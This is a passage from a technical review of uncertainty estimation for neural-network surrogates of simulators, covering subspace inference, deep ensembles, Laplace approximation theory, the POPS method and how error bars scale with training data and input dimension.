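where $\bar\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the average loss over the runs. The standard Bayesian update uses $\beta = N/\sigma^2$, so the variance shrinks as runs accumulate. Their alternative, the mean-loss scaling, uses $\beta = 1/\sigma^2$ whatever the number of runs. That is the same as setting $T = N$, so a thousand runs carry only as much weight as one typical run.

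Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the prior variance is 1, and one direction has an average curvature of 1. The standard update gives a standard deviation of 0.014 with 50 runs and 0.003 with 1,000. The mean-loss scaling gives 0.10 in both cases.

They compared the two scalings in the sine-wave test described earlier, adding directions until the 90% band covered at least 90% of held-out points. With 50 training points, this took 2 directions under the mean-loss scaling and 31 under the standard scaling. With 1,000 points, the mean-loss scaling still took 2, while the standard scaling took 43 and gave a visibly worse prediction and band.

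The extra directions caused the distortion. Under the standard scaling, the first few directions have so little variance that the band covers too few points, so the search goes on to add directions with weak curvature. The data barely restrict these directions, so their variance can be several orders of magnitude larger.

Suppose a weak direction has an average curvature of $10^{-5}$. With 50 runs, its posterior standard deviation is 0.98, about 70 times that of the strong direction above. To first order, a typical step along it changes the output by about 0.003. But if the output also contains a term $-t^2/2$ for a step of length $t$, as in the earlier product of two weights, sampling lowers the mean prediction by about 0.48 and adds a spread of about 0.7. The weak direction therefore adds almost nothing to a linearised band but greatly widens and shifts a sampled one. A search that samples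 the real network can reach its coverage target through these second-order effects, which depend little on where the data are.

Nominal 95% bands covered about 75% of held-out points with 100 training points and 40% with 1,000, when predictions were linearised, at most 50 weight directions were treated as uncertain and the standard scaling was used. For a network with about a million weights and a dataset of 1,030 concrete strengths, the sampled 90% bands covered only about 60% with 50 directions. With the mean-loss scaling, coverage reached 90% with three directions.

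### Does the mean-loss scaling solve the problem?

The low coverage on the sine waves is more simply explained by how it was measured than by an overconfident posterior. Edeling and Coveney compute their bands from weight uncertainty alone, without adding the noise variance, but check them against noisy observations, so a band can miss many observations even if it correctly represents the uncertainty about the function.

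The limit $k\sigma^2/N$ gives a rough idea of how many noisy observations a correct band would cover. With 50 directions and noise of 0.1, the average standard deviation is at most 0.07 with 100 points and 0.02 with 1,000. If these values described the network's errors perfectly, bands of two standard deviations would cover about 75% of noisy observations with 100 points and 34% with 1,000. The measured coverage was 75% and 40%. The fall in coverage is therefore about what correct bands would produce, although this doesn't prove that the bands were correct.

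Under the mean-loss scaling, the limit becomes $k\sigma^2$, which doesn't depend on $N$. One or two directions are then enough to make the band about as wide as the noise, which is why the method needed two directions at both sample sizes. The weight uncertainty mostly compensates for the missing noise term. Adding the noise variance to the band would be more direct, and the weight uncertainty could then shrink with more data.

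A deterministic simulator has no noise for $\sigma$ to represent. If the user estimates $\sigma$ from the training residuals, the estimate is close to zero when the network fits every run. The variance along each kept direction is at most $\sigma^2/\bar\lambda_j$, so the uncertainty band has almost no width at any input, even if the predictions between runs are poor.

The mean-loss scaling also gives up the standard Bayesian update. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that a posterior should narrow as data accumulate and that the standard scaling is not wrong in itself. They argue only that their version works better when a network has far more weights than data and the subspace is small. But if the uncertainty band stays the same between 50 and 1,000 runs, an engineer can't tell from it how much the extra 950 simulations helped.

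Choosing the number of directions also takes held-out data. Edeling and Coveney used about 100 points for concrete. A team with 50 runs might spare ten, and a 90% band would then have to contain at least nine of them. A band with a true coverage of only 80% passes that test 38% of the time, and each direction added during the search gives another chance to pass. Edeling and Coveney also report coverage on the same points they used to choose the number of directions. The search stops when coverage on those points reaches 90%, so a separate test set would be needed to check whether the bands really cover 90%.

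Their third experiment, on a network that generates molecules as strings of characters, suggests that the mean-loss scaling can add too much uncertainty. With fixed weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid molecules. The standard scaling barely changed this number. With the mean-loss scaling, it fell to 6,863 with one uncertain direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three.

### Learning from 60 answers

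The best evidence that a subspace can work with little data comes from a different kind of problem, predicting which of two short clips of simulated robot movement a person would prefer. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained networks to do this with 60 comparisons, plus a small initial dataset that supplied the starting weights and the training path. They kept 200 directions from that path and updated a Gaussian distribution over them after each answer, using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking uncertain quantities as data arrive.

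Over 12 tasks, the method matched or beat deep ensembles, dropout, Laplace and last-layer sampling in the likelihood it assigned to held-out answers, and it was about five times faster than the ensemble. It still performed best when Zhou and Biyik limited every method to five sampled networks. On one task with three random seeds, its predicted probabilities had the lowest calibration error, although a deep ensemble had a slightly better Brier score, which measures accuracy and calibration together.

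This doesn't show that subspace bands would cover a simulator's output. Each answer was a choice between two clips, so the tests checked probabilities rather than the coverage of an interval. The held-out comparisons weren't chosen to lie in a gap in the training data. Most of the labels came from a simulated judge, and none of the methods did well on answers from real people with differing preferences.

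Still, unlike Edeling and Coveney's method, this one keeps more directions than there are answers, which matters when data are scarce. Each answer determines about one direction, so the 60 answers leave at least 140 of the 200 directions largely undetermined. These can still contribute uncertainty where there is little training data. A subspace of two or three strongly curved directions lacks these undetermined directions.

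Zhou and Biyik also tried choosing the directions at random. In small subspaces, random directions did worse than directions from the training path, but they matched and sometimes beat them as more directions were added. On average, random directions capture a share $k/P$ of the squared length of any gradient, so keeping 200 directions out of 5,000 makes the band far from the data about five times too narrow. Because this factor is roughly the same everywhere in that region, the user can correct it by raising the prior variance 25-fold. No choice of prior can correct the band for a subspace made only of training gradients, because that subspace leaves out the part of the gradient perpendicular to them.

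## What changes as the number of training points grows or shrinks?

None of the common methods guarantees that doubling the number of runs from 50 to 100 will narrow the error bars or make the surrogate more accurate, though an engineer would expect both. Error bars can be narrow with few runs even when many different functions fit the data, and they can keep shrinking with many runs while the surrogate's error stays the same.

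### How uncertainty should respond to data

Epistemic uncertainty should be large when there are few runs and shrink as more are added. If the simulator has no noise, the uncertainty should be zero at the runs. How fast it should shrink depends on the problem. For $N$ noisy measurements of one number, the variance of the estimate falls as $1/N$. For a noise-free function of one input that varies like a random walk, the variance midway between two neighbouring runs is proportional to their spacing, so doubling the number of evenly spaced runs halves that variance. The variance falls faster for smoother functions.

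In a Bayesian model that is linear in its weights, with a fixed prior and noise level, a new run never widens the epistemic band at any input. In practice, users often re-estimate the prior and noise level as runs arrive, and the band can then widen. For example, if five runs lie on a straight line and the sixth is far from it, the engineer should become less certain. Uncertainty should therefore fall on average as $N$ grows, but not necessarily at every step.

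| Method | With few runs | At a noise-free run | As runs accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Width depends on the dropout rate and trained weights | Above zero unless every unit's contribution is zero | Narrows only through the weights or a learned rate |
| Linearised Laplace | Close to the prior's width in gaps | At most the assumed noise level | Narrows along each direction that the runs determine |
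| Subspace of $k$ high-curvature directions, linearised | Often too narrow in gaps | Variance averages at most $k\sigma^2/N$ | Narrows roughly as $1/N$ in variance, or hardly at all under the mean-loss scaling |
| Deep ensemble | Depends on how differently the members fill the gaps | Near zero if every member fits the run | Narrows as the members agree, even on a shared mistake |

For Laplace, the number of training runs needed for the data to outweigh the prior varies by weight direction. Along a direction with average curvature $\bar\lambda_j$, this happens once $N$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(\tau^2\bar\lambda_j)$. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, one run is enough for a direction with curvature 1, but a direction with curvature $10^{-5}$ needs more than 1,000. In a surrogate trained on 50 runs, the data usually outweigh the prior in some directions but not in others.

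Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained networks with 50 tanh units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They varied the number of training points, $N$, from 5 to 500 and used linearised Laplace with the full covariance matrix. With few points, the average variance depended on the prior. As $N$ grew, it approached a $1/N$ decline for every prior they tried. The task was classification, but they measured the variance before converting the outputs to probabilities, where the formula is much like the one for regression.

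A $1/N$ decline can also be an artefact of the weight decay. If the user keeps the coefficient $\lambda$ fixed, the matching prior variance, $\sigma^2/(N\lambda)$, itself shrinks as runs accumulate, and the posterior variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N(\bar\lambda_j+\lambda)}.$$

This variance falls as $1/N$ even in a completely flat direction, where $\bar\lambda_j = 0$. Going from 50 to 5,000 runs makes the standard deviation there ten times smaller, even though the runs contain no information about that direction. To avoid this, the user has to reduce $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/N$, as the theory of dropout also requires.

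### Image classifiers with few examples

Two early studies of small training sets used image classifiers. In *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained convolutional networks on 1 to 5,000 images per class from CIFAR-10 and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Both datasets have ten classes, so the training sets ranged from 10 to 50,000 images. The study compared a plain network with six uncertainty methods, including dropout, ensembles of five networks and variational inference, and repeated each test five times.

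With few training images, most methods were badly calibrated on test images, so their confidence didn't match their accuracy. Calibration improved as the training sets grew. Ensembles and variational inference did best overall, but no method was clearly best at all sizes. On the training images, every method except one based on gradients was well calibrated even at the smallest sizes. A team that checks its error bars only on its training data could therefore miss the problem.

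In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Surprisingly, epistemic uncertainty rose with more data until the training set reached about 1,000 images, then fell. With small training sets, it was also about the same for right and wrong answers, so it could not be used to identify mistakes.

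Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the size of simpler networks with two hidden layers, using ensembles of ten and dropout with a rate of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty collapsed for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. These networks were even less uncertain about photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen in training, than about ordinary test images. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, uncertainty fell steadily with more data, but it still shrank as the networks grew.

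The uncertainty measure may explain part of the collapse. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. Suppose there are two classes and every network gives each a probability of 50%. Both entropies are one bit, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the networks have learned nothing. If half the networks were certain of one class and half were certain of the other, the measured uncertainty would be one bit.

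Short training could produce networks like these, which don't strongly favor any class. Fellaji and Pennerath trained the simpler networks for a fixed number of passes through the data, 200 on CIFAR-10, so a training set 100 times smaller gave about 100 times fewer weight updates. They did not test this explanation and left the cause open. Regression surrogates use the spread of predictions instead of entropies, but briefly trained networks could still make similar predictions because they all remain close to the nearly flat functions they started with.

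Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network acts like an average of many smaller ones, which would explain why uncertainty shrinks as networks grow. To illustrate the effect of averaging, he trained small networks on four noisy points from a sine wave, divided them into ten groups and compared the groups' average predictions. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks each, the differences between their averages almost vanished. If the predictions of single networks have a standard deviation of 0.4, averages over 64 independent networks have a standard deviation of 0.05. The training set still had only four points, so low disagreement doesn't show that the data have determined the function.

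Rosso and colleagues report a more regular pattern in larger training sets, where epistemic uncertainty on image tasks usually fell as a power of $N$ with dropout, ensembles and a form of Monte Carlo sampling. But uncertainty rose with more data when they combined dropout with a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss, and it stayed constant when they fine-tuned a pretrained language model. These results don't refute the collapse, because their smallest CIFAR-10 subsets had 12,500 images, well above the 1,000 where Fellaji and Pennerath saw the trend reverse.

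### Regression with 100 and 500 points

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, provide evidence closer to surrogate modelling. The true function they used has one input. On the left of the input range it changes rapidly and has almost no noise, and on the right it is simple but noisy. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 units on 50, 100 and 500 points. As a reference, they drew 20 new datasets of each size, trained ten networks on each dataset, and measured how much the 200 predictions varied. The table gives the average epistemic variance at two of the sizes.

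| Method | 100 points | 500 points | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 3.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 1.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 8.8 |
| Laplace | 4.211 | 0.487 | 8.6 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 5.6 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1.0 |

Dropout's variance hardly changed, as expected, because its formula doesn't contain $N$. The ensemble's variance fell, but it was only a sixth of the reference with 100 points and a third with 500. All members of an ensemble train on the same dataset, so their disagreement doesn't measure how much the prediction would change with a different dataset.

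Laplace's bands, by contrast, were too wide. With 100 points, its typical standard deviation was about 2, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. The standard deviation shrank faster than the reference as points were added, but it was still about six times too large with 500 points. It also varied greatly between the five repetitions. Jiménez and colleagues set the prior precision to 1 and the noise to 2, and other settings could have given very different bands.

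They conclude that every method's uncertainty falls below the reference, but in their own averages with 100 points, variational inference, Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were all above it. They attribute the larger values from the Bayesian methods to a failure to learn the function, not to a correct estimate of the variance.

The reference is also incomplete, because it measures how much retrained networks differ and leaves out any error they share. This shared error is a problem for small training sets too. With 100 points, the ensemble's average bias was 0.147 and the typical standard deviation was about 0.08. With 500 points, the figures were 0.100 and 0.06. The bias came mainly from regularisation and limited data, since a network of this size could represent the function.

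Some of this error ended up in the noise estimate. When a network learns a noise variance for each input, the value it tends towards is

$$\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x),$$

the squared error of the prediction plus the true noise variance. On the left of the curve, the ensemble missed the function and reported substantial noise where there was almost none. For a deterministic simulator, the second term is zero, so any noise the network learns is really prediction error.

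Valdenegro-Toro's study also included a small regression test on 25 to 200 points from a noisy sine wave. With fewer than 100 points, the ensemble fitted the curve poorly, but its wide uncertainty bands indicated the poor fit. Dropout followed the curve more closely.

Two other studies found that predictive uncertainty falls with more data. In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), epistemic uncertainty grew as the number of training samples fell. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), the error and predictive uncertainty of graph neural networks both fell with more data, but the posterior over the output layer's weights widened. Both can happen because only uncertainty in directions that affect the output widens the predictive band, so the spread of the weights is a poor guide to the band's width. For example, if one weight has a standard deviation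 of 0.1 and another has 1, an input that uses only the first gives a standard deviation of 0.1, however uncertain the second becomes.

### When more data makes coverage worse

Suppose the true function is $y = x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, with no noise, and the surrogate is a constant. With $N$ runs at random inputs, the best constant is the average of the outputs, which is close to zero. The outputs have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$. If the modeller treats this scatter as noise, the 95% band for the fitted constant has a half-width of

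$$\frac{1.96\times0.577}{\sqrt N} \approx \frac{1.13}{\sqrt N}.$$

The band contains the true function only where $x$ is within this distance of the fitted constant, so it covers the function at about 36% of inputs with 10 runs, 11% with 100 and 3.6% with 1,000. The typical error stays close to 0.577 throughout, because no constant fits the line.

Setting the noise to a small value because the simulator is deterministic makes coverage even worse. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01 and 10 runs, the half-width is 0.006 and the band covers about 0.6% of inputs. Adding the residual scatter to the band as if it were observation noise increases the half-width to about 1.13, which covers every input. But the band is then as wide in the middle, where the error is almost zero, as it is at the ends, where the error is 1.

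The variance formula used by Gaussian processes and linearised Laplace can't reveal such a misfit by itself. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* that the shape of the variance depends on the training inputs but hardly at all on the measured outputs. In the constant example with a fixed noise level, the band would be equally wide if every output were exactly zero and the fit were perfect. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues therefore multiply the variance by a constant calibrated on validation data, which changes its overall width but not its shape.

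Ensembles can't detect an error that all their members share either. For squared error, the members' average error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s-y)^2 = \frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(f_s-\bar f)^2 + (\bar f-y)^2.$$

If five networks predict intrusions of 178, 179, 180, 181 and 182 mm and the true value is 200 mm, the average squared error is 402 mm². The networks' disagreement accounts for 2 mm² of this, and the 20 mm error in their mean prediction accounts for the other 400 mm².

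Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make a similar split for language models, into visible and invisible parts. They argue that the power laws found by Rosso and colleagues describe only the visible part. If so, a smooth decline in an ensemble's or posterior's uncertainty doesn't show that the total error is falling at the same rate. In their own small language models, disagreement changed little with more training data after an initial phase, so even the visible part doesn't always shrink steadily.

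The fall in coverage that Edeling and Coveney measured probably had a different cause, the missing noise term in their bands.

### A posterior that reaches every training point

Swinburne and Perez designed a method for surrogates that can't fit a nearly noise-free simulator. They start from the log-likelihood's penalty for missing a point, which is $e^2/(2\sigma^2)$ for an error $e$ if the posterior has collapsed onto one set of weights. For an error of 0.1, the penalty is 50 when the noise $\sigma$ is 0.01 and 5,000 when it is 0.001. As the noise approaches zero, the penalty stays finite only if the posterior gives some probability to weights that reproduce that point exactly. When no single set of weights fits all the points, the posterior therefore has to stay wide, however many simulator runs there are.

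Their method, called POPS after the "pointwise optimal parameter sets" it uses, has three steps for a model that is linear in its weights:

1. Fit all the data by least squares to get the weights $\hat w$.
2. For each training point, find the weights that reproduce it exactly while fitting the remaining data as well as possible.
3. Draw a box around all these sets of weights, and sample uniformly from it.

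The second step has a formula. If $r_n$ is the residual at point $n$, $g_n$ is the gradient of the output there and $A$ is the inverse of the average of $g_n g_n^{\top}$, the adjusted weights are

$$w_n = \hat w + \frac{r_n}{g_n^{\top}A\,g_n}\,A\,g_n.$$

In the earlier example of a straight line $a + bx$ fitted to the parabola $y = x^2$, the least-squares line is flat at 1/3. Adjusting it to pass through the point at $x = 0$ gives $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, and adjusting it to pass through the point at $x = 1$ gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$. With runs across the whole interval, the box contains $a$ from 0 to 0.5 and $b$ from −0.5 to 0.5. The predictions range from 0 to 0.5 at $x = 0$ and from −0.5 to 1 at $x = 1$. This range contains the parabola everywhere and widens towards the ends, where the line's error is largest. It doesn't shrink as runs accumulate, but it is too wide near $x = 0.58$, where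 the line crosses the parabola and has no error.

Swinburne and Perez fitted a quadratic to 100 points from a sine wave. Standard Bayesian regression underestimated the errors even with bands of three standard deviations, while the POPS range contained the true curve. They also tested a model of the energies of tungsten atoms and the forces on them, with 1,596 weights and up to 129,853 training points. With 33 training points per weight, only 0.2% of test points fell outside the POPS range. The width was also reasonable. With 81 points per weight, the average error predicted from the samples was only 23% larger than the real one. Fitting with POPS took about twice as long as standard Bayesian regression.

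Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* by testing properties of tungsten that were not in the training data. The range of predictions from 500 sampled models missed 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces. It contained the reference values for the energies, volumes and stiffness of 13 crystal structures. The range was sometimes much too wide, and for surface energies the samples' standard deviation was about four times the typical error. They also report that the method predicted and bounded the energy errors of MACE-MPA-0, a large pretrained neural network for atomic simulation.

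These results don't carry over to a network with 2,701 weights and 50 runs. POPS measures misfit from the training residuals and assumes far more data than weights. If the network passes through every run, each $r_n$ is zero, all the adjusted weights equal $\hat w$, and the box shrinks to a point, so the range has zero width everywhere, even between runs. Swinburne and Perez do report that only 2% of tungsten test points fell outside the range with about 100 training points, or 0.06 per weight. A model that fitted those points exactly would have given a range of zero width, so the result must depend on regularisation that left some residuals. They leave a fuller treatment of small datasets to future work.

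### Which failure to look for

For a deterministic simulator, the training residuals indicate which problem is more likely. If they are well above the solver's numerical error after thorough training, the surrogate can't match the simulator, or its regularisation prevents it. The main danger is then that the posterior or ensemble narrows around the wrong function, and this danger grows with $N$. If the surrogate fits every run, the main danger is between the training points, where dropout's uncertainty may not widen, ensemble members may agree by accident, a small subspace may omit the directions that matter, and Laplace estimates depend on the prior. These failures occur mostly at small $N$. Dropout can also fail at large $N$, because its uncertainty can stay wide after the data have determined the function.

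Small residuals don't rule out misfit between the runs, so it also helps to compare how fast the band and the held-out error shrink. Suppose a 95% band has the correct coverage at first, and each doubling of the data narrows it by a factor of $\sqrt2$ but reduces the errors by only 10%. If the errors are Gaussian, coverage falls to 88% after one doubling and 77% after two, even though the predictions improve each time.

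## What changes as the number of inputs or weights rises?

The "dimension" of a surrogate can mean its number of inputs, $d$, or its number of weights, $P$. The number of inputs determines how thinly a fixed number of runs fills the design space, while the number of weights affects how hard the posterior is to approximate. Either can rise with little or no change in the other. For example, a network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units has 2,701 weights. With ten inputs it has 3,151, only 17% more, but the same runs are far sparser. If the one-input network's hidden layers are doubled in width instead, it has 10,401 weights and the data are as dense as before.

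### More inputs leave more of the space empty

Trying five settings of each input in every combination takes 25 runs with two inputs, 3,125 with five, and about 9.8 million with ten. Fifty runs are equivalent to a grid with about seven settings per input with two inputs, 2.2 with five, and 1.5 with ten.

If every input is scaled from 0 to 1, and a new design counts as close to a run when it differs by at most 0.1 in each input, the designs close to one run fill a cube with sides of 0.2. With two inputs, 50 well-placed runs can put every design close to some run. With five inputs they can cover at most 1.6% of the space, and with ten at most 0.0005%. The crash team from the first section has five inputs and 50 runs, so almost every design it asks about has no close run. Many designs also lie near the edge of the range. The chance that a random design has at least one input in the outer tenth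 at either end is 36% with two inputs, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

Far from the training runs, the width of the uncertainty band depends mostly on each method's assumptions, such as the prior or the architecture. The same change to a network can widen one method's band and narrow the other's, even if the runs and the predictions stay the same. Suppose an engineer makes the last hidden layer four times as wide. If the units share the output equally, dropout on that layer gives half the previous standard deviation. Under linearised Laplace with a fixed prior variance, the extra output weights double that layer's contribution to the standard deviation far from the data, provided the units' activations keep their size.

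A problem can also be easier than its number of inputs suggests. Eleven runs are enough to determine a noise-free linear function of ten inputs. If a function depends on only two of its ten inputs, the 50 runs are as dense in those two as they would be in a two-input problem. A Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each input can learn which inputs matter, but it has to estimate ten length scales from the same 50 runs.

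### How much data the Laplace approximation needs

Theorems on the effect of the number of weights bound the total variation distance between the Laplace approximation and the exact posterior. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.03, a region with 95% probability under the Gaussian has between 92% and 98% probability under the exact posterior. The same guarantee holds for a band of predictions from the real network, because every event about a prediction is also an event about the weights. But the guarantee concerns only the exact posterior, so it does not show whether the band contains the true function.

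The Gaussian keeps the quadratic part of the log-posterior and leaves out the cubic part. To see how $P$ enters, rescale the weights so that the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical sample then lies at a distance of about $\sqrt P$ from the peak. In a well-behaved model, the coefficient of the cubic part is about $1/\sqrt N$, so at that distance the cubic part can be as large as

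$$\frac{(\sqrt P)^3}{\sqrt N} = \sqrt{\frac{P^3}{N}}.$$

This is small only if $P^3 \ll N$ ($\ll$ means "much smaller than"), and earlier proofs required this condition. More recent proofs bound the slope of the cubic part instead. The slope grows with the square of the distance, which gives an error of about $P/\sqrt N$, so these proofs need only the weaker condition $P^2 \ll N$.

Katsevich (2023) proved in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* that the Laplace approximation in general needs $P^2 \ll N$ to be accurate. In one logistic regression model, the distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation is at least a constant times $P/\sqrt N$. In a model of counts in several categories, the distance scales as $c\,P/\sqrt N$, where $c$ is at least 1 and may grow with $P$, so the approximation may need even more data in that model.

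For a network with $P = 2{,}701$ weights, $P^2$ is about 7.3 million. Katsevich also derived a correction that adds back the cubic term the Laplace approximation drops, leaving an error of order $P^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs. This is the square of $P/\sqrt{N}$, so the correction helps when that ratio is already small. With 50 runs the ratio is about 382, and squaring it makes the bound worse.

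### Why the effective dimension can replace the weight count

The prior can make these numbers less restrictive. A Gaussian prior adds only a quadratic term to the log-posterior, so it adds nothing to the cubic part that the Laplace approximation leaves out. In directions where the prior dominates, the posterior can therefore be close to Gaussian even with very little data. Only the directions in which the data outweigh the prior need to be counted.

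*Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (Spokoiny, 2022) made this precise with an effective dimension. For a linearised network, this equals MacKay's $\gamma$, the effective number of directions in weight space that the data determine. A network with 10 well-determined directions and 2,691 flat ones has an effective dimension of about 10.

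Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, combined this idea with the sharper proofs. Their bound is the product of an effective dimension and a factor for how far the log-posterior is from quadratic. Both depend on a matrix that the user chooses to balance them, since a larger matrix reduces the second factor but raises the effective dimension. They tested this on a problem modelled on medical imaging, recovering a function from blurred, noisy measurements. Under mild assumptions, their bound for this problem did not depend on the number of unknown coefficients.

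| Work | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier proofs | $P^3 \ll N$ | Sufficient, up to model-dependent factors |
| Spokoiny | Cube of the effective dimension $\ll N$ | Sufficient |
| Katsevich | $P^2 \ll N$ | In general necessary |
| Katsevich and Spokoiny | Square of their effective dimension $\ll N$ | Sufficient, up to model-dependent factors |

Spokoiny also found that a weaker condition, an effective dimension much smaller than $N$, is enough for the posterior to concentrate around its peak, though it may not be Gaussian there. The Laplace approximation's error is also much smaller for events that are symmetric about the peak, such as a central 95% band in a linearised network. Where the error for general events is about 0.1, it is about 0.01 for symmetric ones.

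A network's effective dimension depends on the amount of data. With a prior that does not change with $N$, it approaches the full number of parameters as data accumulate, according to *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022). With few runs it is small, since it cannot exceed $N$ for a surrogate with one output. For 50 runs, the squared condition requires an effective dimension well below 7, and the cubed condition requires one well below 4. A network that fits every run of a nearly noise-free simulator has an effective dimension close to 50, so it fails both of these conditions and the condition for concentration.

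Lower noise does not always help, even though Katsevich and Spokoiny allow $N$ to stand for the inverse noise level instead of the sample size. The earlier product model, $f = ab$ with one run that fixes the product at 1, shows why. Its effective dimension is only about 1, but the weights that fit the run lie on a curve. Less noise holds the posterior more tightly to that curve, while the Gaussian still extends along a straight line. At a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the factor for non-quadratic shape is at least 5, and it doubles each time the noise halves. The bound on total variation distance is then uninformative, because that distance can never exceed 1.

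### Why neural networks fall outside the theorems

The theorems assume a single best setting of the weights, with the loss curving upwards in every direction around it. Katsevich also requires the loss to keep rising at a minimum rate further away. Spokoiny calls the classical assumption of global concavity unrealistic for deep networks.

Symmetry alone violates the first assumption. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, reordering the units, or flipping the signs of the weights into and out of any unit, doesn't change the output. This gives more than $10^{79}$ equivalent settings of the weights. A Gaussian around one of them has a total variation distance of almost 1 from the full posterior, even though leaving out the others doesn't affect the predictions. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that the error bars are wrong. The theorems also don't cover cases where training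 runs reach solutions that make different predictions.

Linearised Laplace does not need these conditions, because a model that is linear in its weights has an exactly Gaussian posterior for any $P$ when the noise is Gaussian, even with flat directions. Its error comes from the linearisation, and these theorems do not measure that error.

Theory for very wide networks gives the Laplace approximation some support. Raha and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks become Gaussian processes as their width goes to infinity, and they conclude that the Laplace approximation becomes exact in that limit. This limit fits scarce data better than the classical theory does, since the width grows while the number of runs stays fixed. But an infinitely wide Bayesian network with one hidden layer gives the same bands as a network in which only the output weights are uncertain. Linearising all the weights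 adds variance from the hidden layer, so the resulting Gaussian process generally has different bands from the Bayesian network's.

Raha and colleagues also cite work showing that fluctuations around the training path are approximately Gaussian in networks of large but finite width, which supports their local interpretation of the method. They acknowledge that no general theory establishes more than this.

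### The Neural Testbed: two inputs, then fifty

The experiments on dimension predate much of this theory. *Evaluating Predictive Distributions* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Neural Testbed, a benchmark that generates classification problems from random networks. It varied the number of training points from 1 to 1,000 and used three levels of noise, but every problem had two inputs, so the testbed measures the effect of the amount of data but not the effect of $d$.

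Its main contribution is to score joint predictions, which give probabilities for many outcomes together. Osband and colleagues use a coin to show why this matters. One forecaster thinks each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it is always heads. Both give tails a 1/3 chance on the first toss, but the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a chance of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3. The same difference matters to an engineer who needs to know whether ten similar designs could all exceed a safety limit.

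On single predictions, no method did significantly better than one well-tuned network. On joint predictions for 100 inputs, a Monte Carlo sampler related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best, but it needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods. Plain deep ensembles and dropout approximated the joint distribution poorly. Ensembles did better when each member included a prior function, a fixed random network whose output is added to the member's own. Prior functions keep the members' predictions different where there are no training data. The benchmark did not include Laplace.

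The benefit of prior functions was clearest when data were few. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), which used the same benchmark, also found them necessary for good performance with little data. They should also matter for surrogates with many inputs, because almost all of the input space is far from the training data. However, the user has to choose the scale of the prior functions, much as they have to choose the prior variance in Laplace.

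A separate test used 50 inputs. A program chose repeatedly among 1,000 actions, each time drawing one plausible network from the method's posterior and taking the action for which that network predicted the most reward. The joint scores from the two-input problems correlated strongly with the reward lost in this test, but the single-prediction scores did not correlate significantly. So a ranking of methods by joint score at two inputs can still hold at 50. Neither test measured how the error bars changed between two inputs and 50.

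### Ship loads and wave turbulence with 2 to 20 inputs

Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis varied the number of inputs in *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures* (2024), first reported in the preprint *Evaluation of machine learning architectures* (2023). One problem was to predict the bending load on a ship's hull from coefficients that describe the waves. Random waves before each episode made this output noisy. The other problem was to predict the highest wave in a deterministic model of wave turbulence, where rare inputs produce extreme waves.

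| Problem | Inputs | Training points | Equivalent grid points per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship loads | 2 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Ship loads | 4 | 462 | 4.6 |
| Ship loads | 10 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| Wave turbulence | 2 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Wave turbulence | 4 | 462 | 4.6 |
| Wave turbulence | 20 | 10,000 | 1.6 |

The crash team's 50 runs with five inputs are about as sparse as the 2,000 ship simulations with ten, by the measure in the last column. The networks had eight hidden layers of 250 units, or about 440,000 weights. Going from 2 to 20 inputs raised the number of weights by only 1%, so the study varied the number of inputs $d$ while the number of weights $P$ stayed nearly fixed.

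Guth and colleagues used two measures together. The first was the distribution of normalised residuals,

$$z_i = \frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

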